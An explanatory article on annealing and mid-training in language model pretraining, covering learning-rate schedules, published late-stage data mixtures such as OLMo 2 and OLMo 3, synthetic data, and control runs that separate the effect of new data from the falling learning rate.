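# Annealing, mid-training and changing data mixtures in language model pretraining

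## What are annealing and mid-training?

Annealing and mid-training are two practices in the late pretraining of large language models. Pretraining is the long first stage of development, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, often trillions of words. Developers rarely use the same mix of text throughout. Towards the end they add more mathematics, code, reference works and question-and-answer material. The phase with this changed mix is called mid-training, and it comes after the main run and before the stages that turn the model into an assistant. Annealing means lowering the learning rate towards zero so that each training step changes the model less, and developers usually do it at the same time as they change the mix.

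People use "annealing" and "mid-training" interchangeably because the two often coincide. *ReMiT* (2026), which proposes steering this phase with reinforcement learning, describes a stage "often termed mid-training or annealing". But a developer can lower the learning rate without changing the data, or change the data at a constant learning rate. Some recent models were trained the second way.

### Learning from text

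A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that did. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, and a model whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, we write as θ, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

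A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it.

To lower the loss, the training program computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moves every parameter a little way downhill. Doing this over the whole corpus for every step would cost far too much, so each step uses a small sample, the batch. Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, write the step as

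$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla f_t(\theta_t)$$

where f_t is the loss on batch number t and η_t is the learning rate. "Small" is relative. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens for their 7-billion-parameter model, or about 4.2 million tokens a step.

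A batch is only a sample of the training data, so its gradient differs from the gradient over all the data. This difference is called gradient noise, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes how to measure the noise during a run with little extra computation, by comparing the length of the gradient before and after it is averaged across machines.

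A model with a single parameter θ shows how noise and learning rate interact. If the loss is ½θ², the slope at any point equals θ and the loss is lowest at θ = 0. At θ = 4 with a learning rate of 0.1, the true slope is 4, so a step moves θ to 3.6. A noisy batch might give a slope of 3 or 5 instead, which moves θ to 3.7 or 3.5, still closer to 0. At θ = 0 the true slope is zero, but batches that give slopes of +1 or −1 still move θ by 0.1 to one side or the other, and this continues for as long as training lasts. A learning rate of 0.01 would shrink these moves to 0.01, but getting from 4 to near 0 would have taken about ten times as many steps. Training therefore commonly starts with a high learning rate and ends with a low one.

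Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code repositories and scientific papers. If source k supplies a share w_k of the tokens, and L_k is the model's average loss on that source, then training pushes down the mixture loss:

$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The gradient of L_w is the same weighted sum of the gradients for each source, so a source's share determines its weight in each parameter update. The shares also affect the training loss even when the parameters stay the same. If a model has a loss of 2.5 on web text and 1.0 on code, its mixture loss is 2.35 with 10% code and 1.9 with 40% code. A drop in training loss when the mixture changes is therefore not evidence of learning, and comparing the model before and after the change requires a fixed set of held-out text.

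### The usual order of phases

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the traditional two-stage scheme. Pretraining starts from random parameters and produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet suited to most practical uses. Post-training then uses further data to draw out particular behaviour, such as following instructions. Two more phases now come between these stages, and the usual order is main pretraining, mid-training, context extension and post-training.

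Main pretraining takes most of the computation. It typically uses short sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, because longer ones require more computation. In mid-training, the model continues to predict the next token, but on a more selective data mixture. Walsh and colleagues use 5–10% of the computation for this stage. Context extension trains the model on longer documents so that it can process hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. Post-training consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces those that score well.

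The distinctions between these stages are less clear in real projects. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (*K2-Horizon*, 2026) pretrained a model of 375 billion parameters on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, changing the data mixture for the second. Mid-training followed on about 1.9 trillion tokens and included context extension. Its four stages raised the sequence length from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 and then to 512,000. At NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 2026) mid-trained on up to 500 billion tokens, mostly from software projects, with a sequence length of 256,000 tokens and a learning rate held constant after a brief warmup. They write that this phase would come before the final long-context stage in a mature pipeline, but for convenience their main runs started from a checkpoint, or saved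 copy of the model, that had already completed that stage.

### Two learning-rate schedules

For years the standard way to lower the learning rate was cosine decay. After a short warmup the rate follows half a wave of the cosine function from its peak η_max down to a floor η_min. With s for the number of steps since the warmup and S for the length of the decay, the formula of Loshchilov and Hutter becomes

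$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi s}{S}\right)$$

Language model developers commonly set the floor at a tenth of the peak. The main alternative is the warmup-stable-decay schedule, or WSD, which Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, proposed for a pair of small models from Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest. Counting steps from the start of training, with the warmup ending at step W, the decay starting at step T and the run ending at step S, it reads

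$$\eta(s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s}{W}\,\eta_{\max} & 0 \le s < W \\[4pt] \eta_{\max} & W \le s < T \\[4pt] f(s-T)\,\eta_{\max} & T \le s \le S \end{cases}$$

Here f is any function that falls from 1 towards 0. The simplest is a straight line, 1 − (s−T)/(S−T). *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports slightly better results with 1 − √((s−T)/(S−T)), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

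Cosine and WSD learning rate schedules differ most in the second half of a run. A cosine schedule that ends at 10% of its peak rate falls to 55% of the peak halfway through the run and to about 12% when the run is 90% complete. A WSD schedule that decays only over the last 10% of the run is still at its peak rate at that point.

With a cosine schedule, the developer has to fix the total length S in advance, because it affects the learning rate at every step. Midway through a long cosine run, the rate has not fallen far enough for a checkpoint to serve as a finished model of half the length. If the developer decides at the end to continue, the rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it again causes loss spikes from which training recovers slowly. In the stable phase of WSD, the rate does not depend on S, so the developer can save a checkpoint at any point, run a short decay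 from it to get a finished model, and continue the main run from the same checkpoint at the undecayed rate.

Branching from one stable run requires much less training when developers want to measure how a model improves with more data. Hu and colleagues measured each model size at six lengths, branching off after 10, 20 and so on up to 60 tokens per parameter, with each decay adding about 10%. This takes 81 tokens per parameter, 60 for the stable run and 21 for the decays, whereas separate runs would take 231. Branching also lets developers try several data mixtures from one checkpoint, which is a large part of why the schedule and the late change of data spread together.

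Using a 36-million-parameter model, Hu and colleagues tested how short the decay can be. Decaying over 10% of the tokens was enough, but 2.5% was not. In the 2024 study of fixed training durations, the benefit leveled off when the decay took up around 20% of training. But in a 200,000-step run, a decay of only 10,000 steps nearly matched a cosine schedule.

Branching does not strictly require a constant phase either. Walsh and colleagues planned a cosine schedule over 5 trillion tokens for their 7-billion-parameter model, but cut it off at about 4 trillion and replaced the remainder with a linear decay to zero. Their earlier experience suggested that this does little harm. The K2 Team, by contrast, held the learning rate constant to the end of main pretraining in all but the smallest of their six models, and averaged the parameters of the last few checkpoints as a substitute for the decay.

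### Where the ideas and names came from

The word "annealing" comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets the structure of a heated metal settle. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the early 1980s, is named after this process. It tries random changes to a candidate solution and keeps every improvement. It also keeps a change that makes the solution worse by an amount Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time, so by the end it accepts almost no changes that make the solution worse. The analogy with neural network training is loose because training has no accept-or-reject step, but both gradually reduce randomness, since a lower learning rate also scales down the noise in every step. Loshchilov and Hutter called their 2016 learning rate schedule "cosine annealing". They used it on image classifiers and raised the rate again at intervals,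 whereas language model developers lowered it only once.

The practice of ordering the data has a separate ancestry. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, asked whether machines, like schoolchildren, learn better when easy examples come first. In one experiment they trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It made the fewest errors when it spent the first half of the allotted time on squares, circles and equilateral triangles only. They described a curriculum as "a sequence of training criteria", each of which reweights the examples of a target distribution P:

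$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

As λ rises from 0 to 1, no example's weight may decrease, the diversity of the data (its entropy) must increase, and the sequence must end with P.

Mid-training does not fit this definition well. It usually moves from a broad mixture to a narrower one, so diversity tends to fall. The late mixture of Walsh and colleagues also leaves out web pages that fail a quality filter, but in a curriculum of the 2009 kind, every page used earlier must also be in the final distribution P. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that "curriculum" now covers any strategic ordering of training data. In that sense, they class mid-training as a coarse curriculum, which orders whole distributions instead of single examples.

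WSD also has a precursor, a "trapezoidal" schedule of the same shape that researchers working on image models described in 2022. Hu and colleagues named it WSD and combined it with a change of data, mixing high-quality and instruction-style text into the decay phase.

The term "mid-training" is harder to define. Walsh and colleagues trace it to two sources from 2024, a paper by Abdin and colleagues and an OpenAI document, and add that training in several stages is an older idea. OpenAI was using the word by that spring. In *Blog post of April2024*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user asked what "domain-specific mid-training" was, quoting an OpenAI text about a custom model for the legal AI company Harvey. The practice was not always called mid-training. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* describes how some developers added a "cool-down"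 step at the end of pretraining to lengthen the context.

### Definitions still differ

Two surveys from October 2025 tried to define mid-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that developers used the term for quite different things. For phi-3.5 it meant adding multilingual and long-context data, for Yi-Lightning a controlled transition between data distributions, and for OLMo 2 annealing on a new mixture. The survey proposed treating mid-training as a separate stage. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defined it as a series of "annealing-style phases" with three components. A few months later, Liu and colleagues still saw no standard definition and gave a much looser one.

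| Source | What counts as mid-training | Learning rate | Context extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and colleagues | A short second stage of pretraining on a smaller, better mixture | Falls in a straight line to zero | Plays no part |
| Tu and colleagues | A distinct stage with the next-token objective and a reserved share of general data | Carries on from pretraining | Included, with any change of architecture it needs |
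| Mo and colleagues | One or more phases between general pretraining and fine-tuning | Decay is one of the three components | Another of the three |
| Liu and colleagues | Any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with some general data kept in | No condition | No condition |

Because of these disagreements, whether a model had mid-training can depend on the definition. Mo and colleagues include DeepSeek-V3 because it had two context-extension phases totalling 120 billion tokens, although it had no separate annealing phase. DeepSeek-V3 would not qualify under Walsh and colleagues' usage.

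The boundary between mid-training and continued pretraining, which means training a finished model further on text from one field, is just as uncertain. Liu and colleagues place it at the point where the share of general data reaches zero. Tu and colleagues also consider whether the new phase continues from the old one's learning rate. The NVIDIA recipe counts as mid-training by Liu and colleagues' criterion, since 20% of its tokens come from the earlier pretraining data, but it sets its own learning rate. Tu and colleagues require next-token prediction too, which would exclude the intermediate stage of reinforcement learning that *Reinforcement Mid-Training* calls mid-training.

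Even the "mid" in mid-training is used loosely. Liu and colleagues expect the phase to be shorter than the pretraining before it. But in their main experiment on code, they introduce the new data after 12.6 billion of 128 billion tokens, so mid-training takes up about nine-tenths of the run.

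## What do developers change in the data late in training?

Late in training, developers shift the data mixture from web text towards mathematics, code and instructions. Published recipes differ widely in how much they change the mixture, how long the late phase lasts and how much of the new text is generated by other language models.

The training text for Meta's Llama 3 (2024) was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. During the main run, Meta raised the share of non-English text, upsampled mathematics, added newer web pages to make the model's knowledge more current, and cut back sources that had turned out to be poor. In the final phase, it lowered the learning rate to zero and upsampled high-quality text from selected fields, but it did not publish the shares. Meta reported that this phase lasted 40 million tokens. At 16 million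 tokens per batch, that would be fewer than three training steps, so the intended figure may have been 40 billion.

### Two generations of OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI has published the full mixtures for two generations of its OLMo models, which makes it possible to calculate the change. Walsh and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 3.9 trillion tokens and then on a 50-billion-token mixture. For the next generation, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens followed by 100 billion. Grouped by type of text, the shares are:

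| Type of text | OLMo 2, early (3.9T) | OLMo 2, late (50B) | OLMo 3, early (5.9T) | OLMo 3, late (100B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 95.1% | 47.2% | 76.1% | 27.4% |
| Academic papers and PDFs | 2.0% | 5.9% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Code | 2.1% | – | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 0.6% | 20.8% | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Encyclopedias | 0.1% | 7.1% | 0.04% | – |
| Questions and answers | – | 2.5% | – | 13.9% |
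| Instructions | – | 16.6% | – | 6.1% |
| Reasoning traces | – | – | – | 8.3% |

From the early to the late mixture, the share of mathematics grows by a factor of about 34 in OLMo 2 and 7.5 in OLMo 3. If papers from the preprint server arXiv also count as mathematics, these factors fall to about 18 and 5.6. The two late mixtures contain almost the same share of mathematics, so the difference comes from the early mixtures. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues already repeated their main mathematical source about 4.5 times during the long first phase.

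Mathematics makes up a much larger share of OLMo 2's late mixture than of its main run, although the late mixture contains only about 10 billion tokens of it, against 24 billion in the main run. The main run is 78 times as long, so its mathematics was spread thinly among web pages.

OLMo 2's developers removed almost all code from the data late in training, while OLMo 3's nearly tripled its share, because the two teams wanted to improve different skills. OLMo 2's late phase was meant mainly to repair weak mathematics, and code was not a target. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues targeted mathematics, code, general knowledge, instruction following and step-by-step reasoning.

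Developers also change which web pages stay in the mixture. Walsh and colleagues kept about a fifth of their web text, using two classifiers to score each page. One was trained to recognise pages that resemble popular Reddit explanations and the model answers in an instruction dataset. The other was trained on more than 400,000 pages that Llama 3 70B had rated for educational value. "High quality" here therefore means text that reads like an explanation or a lesson. Ettinger and colleagues kept the top 10% of their web pages and added a separate crawl of scientific and educational sites.

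Ettinger and colleagues also used different methods to choose the two OLMo 3 mixtures. For the main run, they trained many 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each, giving each model a different mixture. They fitted a regression to predict the error on each task from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average error. For the late phase, they screened candidate sources with microanneals and combined the promising ones in five rounds of full 100-billion-token trial runs. They also tried reusing the balance of web topics found with the small models, but it did no better than the natural balance, and they dropped it.

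### Longer phases and gradual shifts

OLMo's late phases make up less than 2% of all tokens. Other developers change the data in several steps over trillions of tokens. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming model from the software company JetBrains that was trained in three phases. The percentages come from the report, and the token counts in brackets are calculated from them.

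| Phase | Length | Web and general knowledge | Code | Mathematics | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18T | 70% (4.3T) | 23% (1.4T) | 6% (0.4T) | Warmup, then constant |
| 2 | 2.79T | 44% (1.2T) | 42% (1.2T) | 14% (0.4T) | Constant |
| 3 | 1.69T | 23% (0.4T) | 59% (1.0T) | 18% (0.3T) | Falling to zero |

The share of code more than doubles because JetBrains removes the web text, even though each phase contains less code than the one before. Much of the code is also repeated, since the model trains on the whole collection of raw source files three times, with the second pass starting in phase 2 and the third in phase 3.

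Kojic and colleagues also vary the format of the text. In phase 1, they cut half of all documents into three parts and move the middle part to the end, so that the model learns to fill a gap from the text on both sides, a skill that code editors need. In phase 2, they reduce the rate to 10% so that the model reads the newly added reasoning and instruction data mostly in normal order. In phase 3, they return to 50%, but only for source code.

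The data first change in phase 2, while the learning rate is still constant. The same is true of a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. According to the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), the model trained on 0.1 trillion tokens during warmup, 12.4 trillion tokens of varied text, and then 6.5 trillion tokens of better text at the same learning rate. The learning rate decayed over the final 4 trillion tokens. The developers had scored their documents on 20 qualities, such as the density of knowledge and of reasoning, and kept 12.5 trillion tokens. To reach a total of 23 trillion, they repeated the best 6.5 trillion, so the model must have trained on those about 2.6 times on average. They added the second constant-rate stage after comparing this schedule with an ordinary WSD schedule in a smaller model.

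Some recipes change the data only once, then train on the new mixture for a long time. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model at the Chinese video company Bilibili on 2.8 trillion tokens, the last 400 billion of them in the decay phase. Books, encyclopedias, papers and scientific material made up about 10% of the corpus, and the team raised their share in the decay phase. The recipe is probably older than the report's date, because the comparison models are from 2023 and 2024. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a much longer annealing phase of about 6.58 trillion tokens, more than the entire training of OLMo 3. English web text still makes up 36.4% of that phase's data.

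Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, moved furthest from natural web text. Their company, IQuest Research, first trained its Loopie models on four passes over about 570 billion tokens of filtered web pages. The "annealing" pool that followed has 1.26 trillion tokens:

- 27.8% is in the style of fine-tuning data, with questions and worked answers
- 21.9% is specialised synthetic text, such as scientific reasoning and textbook-like mathematics
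- 20.7% is code
- 17.6% is web text that a language model has rephrased
- 10.0% is mathematics from the web
- 2.0% is ordinary high-quality web text

Gao and colleagues keep the learning rate constant throughout, so this is annealing in name only.

Most teams keep more of the earlier data than that. The Japanese project behind the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) drew half of its 1.26 trillion mid-training tokens from the pretraining mixture. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), replay falls from 13% to 9% over three stages of increasing text length, while knowledge-rich text rises from 10.5% to 14.2%. Counting only replayed data understates how much of a late mixture resembles the earlier data, because the new part often contains web text too.

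| Model | Tokens before the last phase | Last phase | Last phase as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9T | 50B | 1.3% |
| OLMo 3 | 5.9T | 100B | 1.7% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1T | 1.9T | 11% |
| Index-1.9B | 2.4T | 400B | 14% |
| Mellum 2 | 9.0T | 1.69T | 16% |
| Nanbeige4-3B | 19T | 4T | 17% |
| Loopie | 2.3–3T | 1.26T | 30–36% |

These percentages leave out separate context-extension phases, except for K2-Horizon, whose mid-training includes one. They also depend on where the late phase is taken to begin. The late data make up 42% of Mellum 2's training and 46% of Nanbeige4's if the phase starts at the first deliberate change of mixture.

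### Why the late mixture is small and selected

If mathematics and instructions are so useful, developers could in principle use the late mixture from the start. The main obstacle is that there is not enough of it. Suppose a source has U different tokens and the model reads each of them r times during a phase of D tokens. Its share of that phase is

$$w = \frac{rU}{D}$$

OLMo 2's math data for late training contains 10.7 billion tokens, so one copy is enough to make up 21% of a 50-billion-token phase. Walsh and colleagues would have had to repeat the data about 76 times to give it the same share of the 3.9-trillion-token main run.

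Repeating data that many times does not help. Kojic and colleagues allowed no dataset more than four passes over the full run, because they found no gains beyond that. Ettinger and colleagues set the limit at roughly four to seven. Repeated four times, OLMo 2's mathematics data would fill only 1.1% of the main run, but 21% of a phase of about 200 billion tokens. Walsh and colleagues reached this limit when they prepared a longer, 300-billion-token version of the late mixture for their larger models. They repeated the mathematics, encyclopedias and question-and-answer text four times, and mathematics still made up well below 21% of the mixture.

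Ettinger and colleagues include a source in the main run only if it can supply enough tokens to make a difference at that scale, and they save valuable but small sources for mid-training. Another reason they hold back question-and-answer and chat data is that it raises benchmark scores so much that it would hide the effects of other sources when they compare candidate mixtures.

Developers may keep the late phase short even when they have plenty of data. Ettinger and colleagues had a pool of 2.2 trillion tokens for their late phase and used 100 billion. They took only 5 billion from one synthetic question-and-answer set of 487 billion tokens. A short phase is practical because a team can run it many times. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the main run took about 45 days, while two parallel mid-training runs, including merging and testing the results, took a day and a half. A team can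 therefore correct a mistake in the late mixture quickly, while correcting one in the main mixture may take weeks.

Developers now also upsample data earlier in training. In OLMo 3's main run, Ettinger and colleagues discarded the weakest web pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. They found this better than keeping only the top quarter and using it once. Older recipes had a sharper contrast between an indiscriminate early mixture and a carefully chosen late one than current recipes do.

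### Synthetic text, instructions and reasoning traces

Repetition raises r in the formula above. Developers can instead raise U by producing more text, and they increasingly use language models to do this. About 99% of the 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics in OLMo 2's late mixture are synthetic. The largest part began as TinyGSM, a set of 11 million school-level word problems with answers in Python code. Walsh and colleagues kept the answers whose code ran and wrote the value of each variable beside the line that computes it. They then had a small Qwen model from Alibaba rewrite the result as a conversation between two students or as a worked solution. The problems stayed the same, but the answers now looked like the ordinary language the model would later have to produce. A much smaller set consists of plain arithmetic, such as 77 × 14 = 1078, to reduce mistakes within longer solutions.

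About 58% of OLMo 3's late mixture is synthetic, while the main mixture is natural text. Ettinger and colleagues had models turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions and Wikipedia passages into reading-comprehension exercises. They also added reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. For one set of these, a program generates a problem, a model from OpenAI writes the reasoning, and another program checks the answers and discards the wrong ones. Some good mathematics and code datasets came from Meta's Llama models and carried licence restrictions, so the team recreated them with Qwen models.

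Synthetic text is not always better than natural text. Ettinger and colleagues tested five kinds of rewritten web text from one NVIDIA dataset and kept only the question-and-answer kind, because the other four did worse than natural pages. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which follows the OLMo 2 recipe with a 150-billion-token mid-training phase, reports that natural web text did better than synthetic text or a mix of the two. The advantage of synthetic text seems to depend on its format and subject.

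Developers also use synthetic text earlier in training. It makes up 15% of Nanbeige4's pretraining tokens. The *K2-Horizon* team produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion. At that volume, limited supply no longer forces a team to save selected text for a short final phase, although this team still changes the mixture later. Its mid-training data have more long documents, reasoning, code and instructions. They also include agent trajectories (records of a model carrying out a task with tools), which many developers leave for post-training. Agent data are still a small part of some mixtures, growing from 1.5% to 3.3% in *ZGCM-1*.

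As late mixtures take in more instructions, they come to resemble fine-tuning. How closely depends partly on the format. Ettinger and colleagues remove the special markers that separate the turns of a chat and join the messages with blank lines, so that they read like any other document. The K2 Team keeps its chat format. *Closing the Loop* (2026) goes further in a mid-training phase of about 100 billion tokens, which follows 210 billion of pretraining. All the text is in the form of instructions and responses, and only the responses count towards the loss:

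$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here m_i is 1 for a token in a response and 0 for a token in an instruction. The model still reads the instruction but is no longer trained to predict it. This is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues also use it in a stage after annealing, which they call supervised pre-training. That stage runs for 2 trillion tokens, about ten passes over the same data, which is far longer than ordinary fine-tuning. In recipes like these, the terms "pretraining" and "post-training" indicate the order of the stages more reliably than the kind of data used.

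Some late mixtures include training questions from the benchmarks on which developers report results. Meta kept the training questions of common benchmarks out of Llama 3's final phase, while Walsh and colleagues included those of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The mixture in *Closing the Loop* includes the training questions of GSM8K, the harder mathematics test MATH and the reading test DROP, after the removal of documents that overlap with the test questions. The German-English model's late pool includes paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks, which make up only about 0.05% of it. These practices don't put the test answers into the training data, but they make scores harder to compare, since one model has been trained on the test's format and another may not have been. Li and colleagues found the effect of instruction data in the decay phase large enough to reorder public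 rankings, so they released one version of their model with it and one without.

### What developers disclose

Li and colleagues also observe that developers rarely disclose in public reports whether pretraining included instruction data. Even developers who release a model's parameters often describe the data only in outline. JetBrains gives shares for three broad categories. Boss Zhipin gives the length of each stage but not its data sources, and Bilibili does not quantify its increase in curated text. The K2 Team, which released its pretraining data and the programs that generate its mid-training data, writes that open-weight releases seldom come with their data or an account of the decisions behind them.

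OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the data mixtures or the lengths of the training phases for their current frontier models, or when they first add instruction or reasoning data. The detailed figures come from other developers, many of whose models are small. OpenAI's use of the term "mid-training" in 2024 suggests that it follows a similar practice, but its mixtures could be quite different from OLMo's.

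## How much of the gain comes from the new data?

The late phase usually raises benchmark scores sharply, but it combines new data with extra training and a falling learning rate. In controlled tests, almost all of the gain on mathematics comes from the new data, while most of the gain on general multiple-choice questions seems to come from the falling learning rate and would have appeared with the old data too.

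Separating the two effects takes a control run, which lowers the learning rate in the same way but keeps the old mixture. If S₀ is the score of the checkpoint before the phase, S_old the score after annealing on the old mixture, and S_new the score after annealing on the new one, then

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_0 = (S_{\text{old}} - S_0) + (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of annealing, and the second is the effect of the new data.

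### OLMo 2's control run

Walsh and colleagues included such a control when they compared seven mixtures for OLMo 2. Every run started from the same 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, which had already been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and continued for 50 billion more while the learning rate fell linearly to zero. The team used four measures: an average over multiple-choice tests (OLMES), an average over tests with short written answers (OLMES-Gen), the MMLU exam questions, and a sample of 200 GSM8K problems.

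| Mixture for the last 50B tokens | OLMES | OLMES-Gen | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Unchanged pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, code and reference text | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web with instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web with mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
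| Filtered web with both | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Annealing on the unchanged mixture accounts for 4.4 of the 6.1 points that the last mixture gains on OLMES, and for 2.0 of the 3.3 points on MMLU. On written answers it accounts for only 1.3 of the 7.0 points. On GSM8K it contributes nothing, and the new data add 19.5 points.

With 200 problems, a score has a standard error of about three points. The drop from 28.5 to 27.0 is three problems and could easily be chance. The gap between 52.0 and 46.5 is eleven problems, which is weak evidence that adding instructions to the mathematics did harm. A gain of 19.5 points, or 39 problems, is too large to be noise.

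The effects of the individual ingredients are harder to isolate. The filtered web mixture was about 19% code, and the three mixtures below it in the table contain almost none, so the jump from 28.5 to 46.0 reflects the removal of code as well as the addition of instructions. The comparison also lacks a run on the new data at a constant learning rate. If the new data and the change in learning rate reinforce each other, part of the gain that the formula assigns to the data depends on the schedule.

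The finished models gained more on GSM8K than these trial runs, because Walsh and colleagues went on to develop better mathematics data. They also averaged the parameters of several late runs for every size except the smallest, which usually adds a little more. These are the scores before and after the late phase:

| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
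| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 26.1 → 51.3 | 72.6 → 79.8 | 80.2 → 83.5 | 88.7 → 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 67.5 → 69.5 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 84.2 → 89.7 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 67.8 → 66.5 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 79.4 → 81.5 | 82.4 → 83.0 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 16.1 → 20.8 | 29.0 → 36.9 | 34.6 → 46.7 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
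| AGIEval (admission exams) | 24.5 → 36.3 | 44.6 → 50.4 | 48.2 → 54.2 | 56.8 → 61.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 11.1 → 16.1 | 27.4 → 31.0 | 31.2 → 35.1 | 38.5 → 43.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 50.1 → 54.7 | 74.6 → 78.0 | 80.3 → 81.9 | 85.4 → 88.0 |
| **Average** | 31.9 → 43.7 | 53.0 → 62.9 | 58.9 → 68.3 | 66.3 → 73.3 |

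The 7-billion-parameter model's average rises by 9.9 points. Almost two thirds of that comes from two tests, GSM8K (up 43.4) and DROP (up 20.1), while the other eight rise by about 4.5 points on average. This smaller gain is close to what annealing on unchanged data gave on OLMES, although the sets of tests differ. A higher benchmark average can therefore look like a broad improvement when much of it comes from large gains in one or two weak skills.

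The total gain shrinks with model size, from 11.8 points at 1 billion parameters to 7.0 at 32 billion. The largest model already solved 56.2% of the GSM8K problems before the phase began, so it had less room to improve.

### Why the training loss cannot settle the question

Training loss often falls suddenly at the start of the late phase, but the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much the model has learned. Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025), in *MiniLingua*, describe such a fall in a 1-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages. In the last tenth of the run, they raised the share of high-quality text to 30% and lowered the learning rate to zero. They attribute the fall to the high-quality text, on which a language model naturally has a lower loss.

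If the shares change from w to w′ while training moves the parameters from θ to θ′, the change in the mixture loss has two parts:

$$L_{w'}(\theta') - L_w(\theta) = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,L_k(\theta) + \sum_k w'_k\,\bigl(L_k(\theta') - L_k(\theta)\bigr)$$

The first sum is the effect of reweighting the sources with the model unchanged, so only the second sum measures learning. The two sums can have opposite signs. In the earlier example of web text and code, raising the share of code from 10% to 40% lowers an unchanged model's loss from 2.35 to 1.9. If training also raises the loss on each source by 0.05, the overall loss still falls from 2.35 to 1.95.

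The same problem arises when comparing different models. OLMo 2 had a higher training loss than its predecessor, OLMo-0424, which Walsh and colleagues attribute to the change of data. Yet the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 averages 62.9 on the ten tests, compared with 50.7 for the older model.

Measuring the loss on a fixed set of held-out text prevents changes in the text from affecting the measurement, but any drop still combines the effects of the new data and the learning rate. In a comparison of schedules by Li and colleagues, the loss under WSD fell quickly as soon as the decay began, even though no new data was introduced. The drop in MiniLingua's loss probably has both causes, but without a control run we can't tell how much each contributed.

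### Runs that vary the mixture

Li and colleagues also tested whether the schedule and the data have independent effects. They trained with cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated text in the last 10% of training. WSD with the extra curated text did best, averaging 38.10 on six tests where guessing would give about 25. Under the cosine schedule, the same change slightly lowered the score. In their comparison on unchanged data, a 100-million-parameter model reached nearly the same final scores with either schedule.

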